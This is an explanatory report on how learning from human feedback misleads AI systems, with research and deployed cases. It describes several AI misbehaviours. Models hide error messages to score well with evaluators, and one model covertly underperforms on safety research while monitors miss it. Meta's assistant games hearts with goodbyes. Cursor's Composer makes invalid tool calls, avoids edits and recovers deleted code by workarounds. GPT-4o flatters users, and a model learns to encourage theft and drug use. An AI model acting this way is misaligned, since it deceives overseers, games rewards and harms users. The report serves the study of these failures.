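Here "value" means the total reward the learner can expect from that point on. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −1 and deserves blame. The best action's advantage shrinks toward zero as the learner picks it more often, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising it.

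The researchers built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. Positive feedback makes the action just taken more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Because COACH treats feedback as a direct instruction to change the policy, it doesn't need to predict future praise and plan how to collect it. In the garden, −1 for stepping off the path makes the dog less likely to step off again, and +2 for returning makes it more likely to return if it does step off.

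COACH also fixes a problem with Knox and Stone's TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted approval. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once. Because this was less than the rapid bursts of reward it had received earlier, the predicted approval for staying still fell, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

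With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned only the three simplest. This was more a demonstration than a test, because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper, who knew how the algorithm worked and chose a training strategy to suit it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

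COACH doesn't eliminate reward cycles entirely. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the algorithm also credits feedback to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ with each step back. In the garden, stepping off the path then gets −1 directly and +2λ from the praise for coming back. If λ is above 0.5, the sum is positive and COACH reinforces the detour. This wouldn't happen if people's feedback exactly matched the advantage, because a dog that always returns to the path would get no praise for returning, and each detour would total −1. But participants in the dog-training experiments reduced their praise only slowly, so the loop could last for quite a while.

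Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH also doesn't account for how much less later rewards should count than earlier ones. As a result, it can settle on a plan that is too long-sighted. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges when the trainer's feedback is the task's true reward, a verdict of right or wrong, or the advantage. But the trainer has to use one of these schemes consistently, and the −1, +2 and +3 in the garden fit none of them. Each remedy therefore replaces one assumption about trainers with a better one, and can still fail when trainers don't behave as it assumes.

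### Engagement and considered preference

Unlike praise, watch time and clicks aren't meant to guide the learner, and people often do things they wouldn't choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

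Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side, and counts only the considered side's benefit as what the user wants. The user goes through a series of items, such as videos. After each item, the impulsive side moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the considered side thinks. The considered side gets an average value v from each item for as long as it stays interested, and after each item its interest survives with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average, this gives:

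session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user still wants, and the second covers those they keep watching on impulse. When making a considered choice, the user anticipates this impulsive watching and stays off the platform if the net benefit would be negative.

The table shows some examples, with v at 1.5 and W at 1.

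| Content | p | q | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 items | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 items | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 items | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 items | 0.1 |
| Too hard to stop | 0.85 | 0.90 | none | 0 |

A platform that sees only session lengths can't distinguish the second row from the third, although the user is seven times better off in one than in the other. If the platform can change only p, raising it makes sessions longer until the user gets no benefit from visiting and is indifferent between visiting and staying away. If p rises further, the user quits abruptly, after a long period in which the platform seemed to be succeeding. Quitting is a clear correction, but it comes too late to show the platform where it went wrong.

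Content that is hard to stop watching isn't always bad for people. Suppose that more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user's net benefit then rises with session length until p reaches 0.5, where it peaks at 6. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer while the net benefit falls. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, at nearly 19 items, and the net benefit there is again zero.

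Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the errors in their model don't come from pursuing advertising revenue. They recommend using small amounts of other data to learn which kinds of content are like chips and which are like salad, and relying on engagement only where it tracks benefit to the user. The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users' considered preferences are always right about what is good for them, which not everyone would accept.

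### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between what Twitter users engage with and what they want to see, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. For each of 806 recruited users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

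Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their feed. The ratings suggest that this extra time did not mean people valued the political tweets it selected.

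Political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.37 standard deviations. The algorithm also picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their opponents afterwards, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

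The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of the roughly twenty they had seen. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, but mostly because it dropped tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side than before.

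People's considered preferences may be one-sided, so a system that follows them faithfully could still have effects that many people dislike. But the simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had selected half of them. With a larger pool, users might well have picked civil tweets from the other side.

The comparison with the chronological feed also has limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet in a survey, whereas in normal use they would have scrolled past many. The study captured one moment, so it can't show whether the feed changed anyone's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues mention a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found that ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

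The results show that the error depends on the type of content. For most tweets, engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted. A platform that checked only its average satisfaction score would have found a small improvement and missed the error on political tweets. Surveys could reveal such gaps, but platforms still depend mainly on engagement because few users fill in surveys or press buttons such as "Do not recommend".

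### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People can also give careful, honest feedback that is wrong because they don't know what happened. Suppose an assistant installs software and succeeds 70% of the time. Evaluators read a log of what it did and give 1 point if the log is clean and 0 if it contains an error message. An assistant that reports its errors scores 0.7 on average. One that suppresses the error messages scores 1.0, although it fails just as often. An assistant that improved to a 90% success rate but still reported its errors would also score less than the one that hid them.

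Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop a general theory of such cases. They assume that evaluators see only part of an episode, form beliefs about the rest, and judge accordingly:

apparent value = sum, over everything that could have happened, of (how likely the evaluator thinks it is, given what they saw) × (its true value)

Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators saw everything, so it trains the policy to behave in ways that look better to them. Direct preference optimisation does the same because it learns from the same judgements.

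The researchers identify two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, evaluators rate the policy above the best one and overestimate it by more. In overjustification, the policy does worse than the best one because it spends effort preventing evaluators from underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan next week. Their main theorem is that if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happens, and the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best one, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds even with unlimited comparisons.

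Being more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. If evaluators gave only half a point for a clean log, concealment would still score higher, at 0.5 against 0.35 for honest reporting. Suspicion works better if the log looks different after a real success. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves a message, so an empty log means the assistant either never tried or hid a failure. Evaluators who strongly suspect a hidden failure can mark empty logs down until hiding errors no longer raises the assistant's score. In another example, the software installs silently by default, so evaluators who distrust an empty log push the assistant to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

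The proposed remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view when calculating rewards. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The adjusted method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the feedback contained no information about what the evaluator thought of suppressing errors in that case. Real evaluators' beliefs are also unknown and vary from person to person, so the method is far from practical use.

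Lang and colleagues also mention combining partial evaluations that take little effort with complete ones that take more. In the installation example, suppose that evaluators fully inspect a random share of episodes and give a reward of −4 whenever they find a hidden failure. If they inspect 20% of episodes, hiding a failure earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4, or 0 on average, the same as reporting it honestly. If they inspect more than 20%, honest reporting earns more on average. A heavier penalty would allow fewer inspections, but only if the inspectors reliably find what the assistant has hidden.

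### Work that looks right

The same theory can apply when evaluators have access to everything but not enough time to check it. This is roughly what happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where hurried evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The researchers used ordinary RLHF and did not set out to train a misleading model, whereas researchers in some earlier studies deliberately designed brittle rewards for models to exploit.

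The programming task shows how the evaluators went wrong. They could write tests and run the model's program on them. After RLHF, the model wrote more programs that passed all their tests but were partly incorrect. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. To the evaluators, this looks like progress, because a better programmer would also pass more tests and make fewer common errors.

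Wen and colleagues also looked for ways to detect the problem automatically. A technique based on a model's internal activity had worked on models that researchers deliberately trained to mislead people, but it did not work on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. A detector's success on deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that it will catch deception that arises unintentionally.

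These were 2024 models, much weaker than today's, and the evaluators worked without AI help. Hidden faults still occur with more capable models and automated monitors. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that monitors mostly missed this.

### The appeal of agreement

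Even evaluators who have the relevant facts may prefer a reply that agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They used a language model to label how the two replies in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness or politeness, and then estimated how much each difference affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors that people would prefer a reply.

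In one study, people and reward models compared correct answers with persuasive replies that endorsed a user's misconception, and both sometimes preferred the persuasive reply. Assistants at the time behaved as one would expect if they had learned from such choices. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose that an agreeable reply and a frank one are equally good, and that people choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable reply's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the assistant was equally likely to give either reply before training, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the agreeable reply about 88% of the time. In practice, other differences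 between replies will often outweigh this one. But an annotator who looked at a handful of comparisons would hardly notice the original 55% preference.

Sharma and colleagues instructed a reward model to favour truthful replies and used it to pick the best of many candidates. The chosen replies were less sycophantic than those picked using the ordinary reward model. This helps when the reward model can detect false replies but penalises them too little, not when it scores the user's mistake as correct.

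## How deployed systems have exploited the feedback measure

Suppose a reward model scores most replies sensibly but gives its highest scores to one worthless kind of reply, which the assistant writes about once in a thousand attempts. If a developer generates four replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a worthless one is 0.4%. With 1,000 replies the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The reward model is equally accurate each time, but a larger search for high scores is more likely to find the replies that it scores wrongly.

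This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it over-optimisation when further training raises the proxy but lowers true quality. They have measured it many times in experiments, and Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each described how a deployed system went wrong while training on users' reactions.

### How quality rises and then falls

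Best-of-n sampling means generating n replies and keeping the one that scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it affects the quality of replies. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then picked replies using the smaller models' scores and checked how the gold model scored the same replies.

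The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was:

R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the same measure of drift that the KL penalty uses. The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With a at 1 and b at 0.1, the improvement is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. Halving b would move the peak to d = 10 and double its height, so a better reward model allows more optimisation before quality falls.

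The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. It also moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Random errors in the reward model do not necessarily make quality fall. If the errors and the true quality both follow bell curves of the same width, half of any apparent improvement is real, so quality keeps rising however hard the developer searches for high-scoring replies. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall they observed requires some other kind of error, such as a type of bad reply that gets exceptionally high scores.

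Later work found the same effect in newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality under direct preference optimisation, as judged by GPT-4, rises and falls along much the same curve as in reinforcement learning, even though the method has no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for the length of replies did not solve the problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 replies. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the Bradley-Terry picks lowest.

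More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare training on a reward to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of a million draws is better than the best of a thousand, but not by much. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M replies, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. The KL distance K limits the improvement as well, and the smaller limit applies. Roughly:

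largest possible improvement ≈ s × √(2 × min(K, ln M))

where s is how widely the quality of replies varies. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences and much smaller models learned from them. When the preferences contained no random errors, the square root of ln M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the best improvement each dataset allowed. A developer with 500 times as much data can therefore let the model drift somewhat further, but nowhere near 500 times as far.

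In all of these experiments, a model acts as the judge in place of people. The experiments therefore measure how well a reward model imitates that judge, but not whether the judge's reactions reflect what people want. At Meta, the assistant went wrong even though the reward model predicted users' reactions very well.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in live tests. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the assistant's tone or style.

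The researchers trained three versions of the assistant. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements.

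| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 280 more per million messages. The smaller increase is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

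In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. After training, the assistant sometimes said goodbye to people who had just arrived, answering one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." When another user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

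Goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts, though. If they were still twice as likely to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would have increased hearts by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone, since the largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. It is harder to say whether the warmth was also reward hacking, because some users may have wanted a more cheerful assistant. But the helpfulness score fell by 16%, which Meta could not have learned from the heart count.

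The researchers found the goodbyes by reading conversations. This exploit was new, and no automatic check covered it. They had guarded against a familiar exploit, in which a model writes longer replies because the reward model scores them higher, and reply length barely changed. Han and colleagues admit that reading conversations does not scale and can miss subtler changes.

They responded by putting less weight on hearts. They report no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, although that version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the version without hearts. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in answer to a greeting.

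### Broken tool calls and needless questions at Cursor

The first model Cursor trained on users' live reactions was Tab, which suggests code completions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor, and learns from which suggestions programmers accept or reject. Cursor's Composer model does longer tasks, so its rewards have to come from less direct evidence, such as what happens to its edits. For each new version, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current one, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

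Jackson and colleagues report that in live comparisons this raised the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less. The gains are modest and were published without margins of error, but a company that can release several versions a day could accumulate many of them.

The company described two exploits. In one, Composer made invalid tool calls, which kept its likely failures out of the training data. In the other, it asked questions instead of making edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if the user removes it. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept averages −0.2 points, while a question earns 0. Training will therefore favour a question whenever an edit is more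 likely to be removed than kept.

Composer began putting off risky edits by asking for clarification. Some of those questions would have been useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too often. The share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. The company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilised.

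### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. They write that a model that exploits the reward in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

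That last claim is true, but its "if" assumes the problem is already solved. The company's own examples don't show users catching the cheating, either. Monitoring exposed the needless questions, and the company does not explain how it discovered the deliberate tool errors. A programmer who received a question instead of an edit may well have been annoyed, but had no edit to remove. The measure of how many edits survive might even have improved, since an agent that attempts only easy edits will have fewer of them removed.

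Cursor has also caught its models cheating in simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes monitoring the agent during this training and adding rewards to correct bad habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate cheating by a later model. In one kind of exercise, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a software library's interface. Cursor found these workarounds using AI agents that monitored the training.

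Training with real users has some advantages over training in simulated environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes detect when it is running in a fake environment. A model trained in real projects has no difference between real and fake environments to learn. Programmers will also quickly undo an edit that breaks their program, so crude cheating on the task itself is unlikely to keep earning reward for long.

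The argument is therefore strongest for faults that users notice quickly and respond to in a way that affects the reward. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit contains a security flaw that someone finds a month later, the model will already have received its reward. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished work.

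### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it attributed the behaviour to a combination of changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

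OpenAI said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly, and it attributed no particular effect to the fresher data. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

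A small shift in weights could have been enough to favour flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 2 points lower on users' ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, even though neither the main reward nor the users have changed.

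Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update after its release and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. User feedback was therefore very probably an important cause of the sycophancy, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of it the feedback produced.

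OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model in a live comparison, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

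Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and, citing three employees, that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

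OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising bad ideas. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

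People in the test liked a model that many others complained about within days. OpenAI admits that its live tests lacked signals detailed enough to reveal sycophancy. Its earlier remark about short-term feedback suggests another reason. A compliment can be pleasant the first time, and a user may need many conversations, or other people's screenshots, to realise that the assistant compliments everyone.

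Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people continued to use a model that its maker considered too flattering. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less sycophantic.

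OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good. But commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

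### Who noticed

The feedback used for training did not reveal the fault in any of these cases. Meta's model received more hearts as it said goodbye more often, and OpenAI's test users approved of the flattering model. Cursor's Composer learned to act in ways that produced no negative feedback. Meta employees found the problem by reading conversations, and Cursor employees found it by tracking how often the agent edited code. OpenAI's employees also had some warning, but the company acted only after the release, when users complained publicly.

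ChatGPT's users did get the update withdrawn, mostly by describing in words what was wrong with it. A thumbs-down applies to one reply and gives no reason, whereas in a complaint users can explain that the assistant praises everything. But complaints work only if users can recognise the fault and somebody at the company investigates. Companies can report only the faults they find, so these cases can't show how often a system exploits its feedback without anyone noticing.

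After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started looking for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until months later, when users and staff noticed a bigger increase in GPT-5.4.

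Goblins were most common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of all replies but two thirds of all mentions of goblins, so its replies mentioned them about 78 times as often as other replies did. OpenAI had used a special reward to train this personality, and in 76% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score replies higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The faulty proxy in this case was a reward OpenAI had designed itself, and users' complaints helped to expose it.

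As the model mentioned goblins more often in training with the Nerdy instructions, its mentions rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions. Some of its replies then went into the training data for later models, where OpenAI found goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

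## How training on feedback can teach a system to influence users

Meta's assistant said goodbye too often and Cursor's agent asked needless questions, but neither exploit depended on changing what users wanted. An assistant can also earn more reward by changing its users, for example by talking them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. This can happen without any developer intending it, because if users tend to give better ratings after their preferences shift, training will reinforce whatever the assistant did to shift them.

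### When changing someone's preferences pays

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They describe the user at each moment by a state θ, which covers everything that affects how the user judges the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. A recommender trained on clicks over a long session then maximises

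total reward = r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + r(θ₃, a₃) + …

where a₁ is the first action, a₂ the next, and so on. The user judges each action by the preferences they have at the time, which may be the result of earlier actions. In this framework, a system influences the user if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence the user if every policy with the highest possible reward does so.

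Suppose someone who wants to save money asks an assistant for advice over three turns. They would rate honest advice 0.5 each time. The assistant could instead use the first turn to persuade them that they deserve to treat themselves. They would rate that reply 0.4, but from then on they would rate any reply that endorses a purchase 0.9. Before the conversation, they would have rated such replies 0.1.

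| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Influence, by the user's preferences at each turn | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Influence, by the user's original preferences | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An assistant trained to maximise the total rating over the conversation will choose influence, although the user would rank it far below honest advice under their original preferences. Influence earns 0.1 less than honest advice in the first turn and 0.4 more in every later turn, so its advantage grows with the length of the conversation. Over ten turns, influence earns 8.5 and honest advice earns 5. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases where a user has two possible sets of preferences and one action can permanently switch the user from one set to the other. If the best average reward after the switch is higher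 than the best average without it, influence is optimal whenever the system plans far enough ahead.

Training on single turns removes this route, because the assistant then compares 0.4 with 0.5 and gives honest advice. But it will still exploit feedback that is flawed from the start. If the user already gives 0.9 to replies that endorse a purchase, the assistant will endorse purchases without having to persuade the user first.

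Short horizons can create a problem that longer ones would solve. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so only a system that counts future clicks is rewarded for avoiding it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

### Whose preferences should count

The developer could judge the whole conversation by the user's original preferences, which favour honest advice by 1.5 to 0.6. But this would disregard changes of mind that people sometimes make for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would eventually have begun to question them. Retraining may not help, because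 a user who has been kept from changing his mind will still endorse the same patterns.

Serving a user's original preferences can also lead an assistant to influence the user. For example, a man's greatest ambition might be to be a poet, even though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition will motivate him to become one and keep him writing long after he wants to stop.

Judging by final preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. If the user in the three-turn case later approves of the persuasion too, each turn scores 0.9, and influence scores 2.7 in total. Influence can raise the score even in a single turn, because the user gives the rating after their preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF resembles this standard, since people judge replies after reading them, when any flattery has already affected them.

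They compare five other standards, and each has a cost:

- Judging by the preferences the user would have had without the system gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward some kinds of influence.
- Forbidding any departure from how those preferences would have developed may leave the system with little it can do.
- Looking only one step ahead makes the system less capable and permits clickbait.
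- Choosing one set of preferences as the correct one requires somebody to decide which.
- Acting only when every version of the user would prefer the result to inaction protects all of them, but may permit nothing at all.

In one example of the last problem, a system could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't want conspiracy content now but would want it after he changed, so only inaction by the system is acceptable to him both before and after the change.

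The calculations can't show which changes are legitimate. The figures in the three-turn case could also describe a tutor who bores a student for one lesson and leaves them enjoying mathematics, and most people would welcome that influence. The examples are also small and invented, and the designer knows the user's preferences exactly. They prove that an incentive can exist, but not that training will produce the strategies it rewards.

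### What simulated users taught an assistant

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 starting prompts for four settings, and another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers marked the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these marks using KTO, then used the updated model in the next round.

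| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Apparent success | To hide errors or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Conversations after a risky choice they had enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks and encourage the choice |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

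In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained assistant called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the advice setting, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the assistant told the patient to trust their gut.

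The starting model rarely behaved like this, apart from some cases in the advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because under KTO the model could find new strategies only through random variation in its replies. They got similar results with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

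Most of this behaviour exploits flawed feedback rather than gradually reshaping preferences in the way Carroll and colleagues describe. The therapy and political conversations lasted one turn, and their users wanted encouragement or agreement from the start. The advice setting comes closer because the assistant changes what the user does, which changes later ratings. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where the theory predicts a stronger incentive to influence users. Training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than with one or two turns, so they could not properly test that prediction.

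### When only 2% of users are gameable

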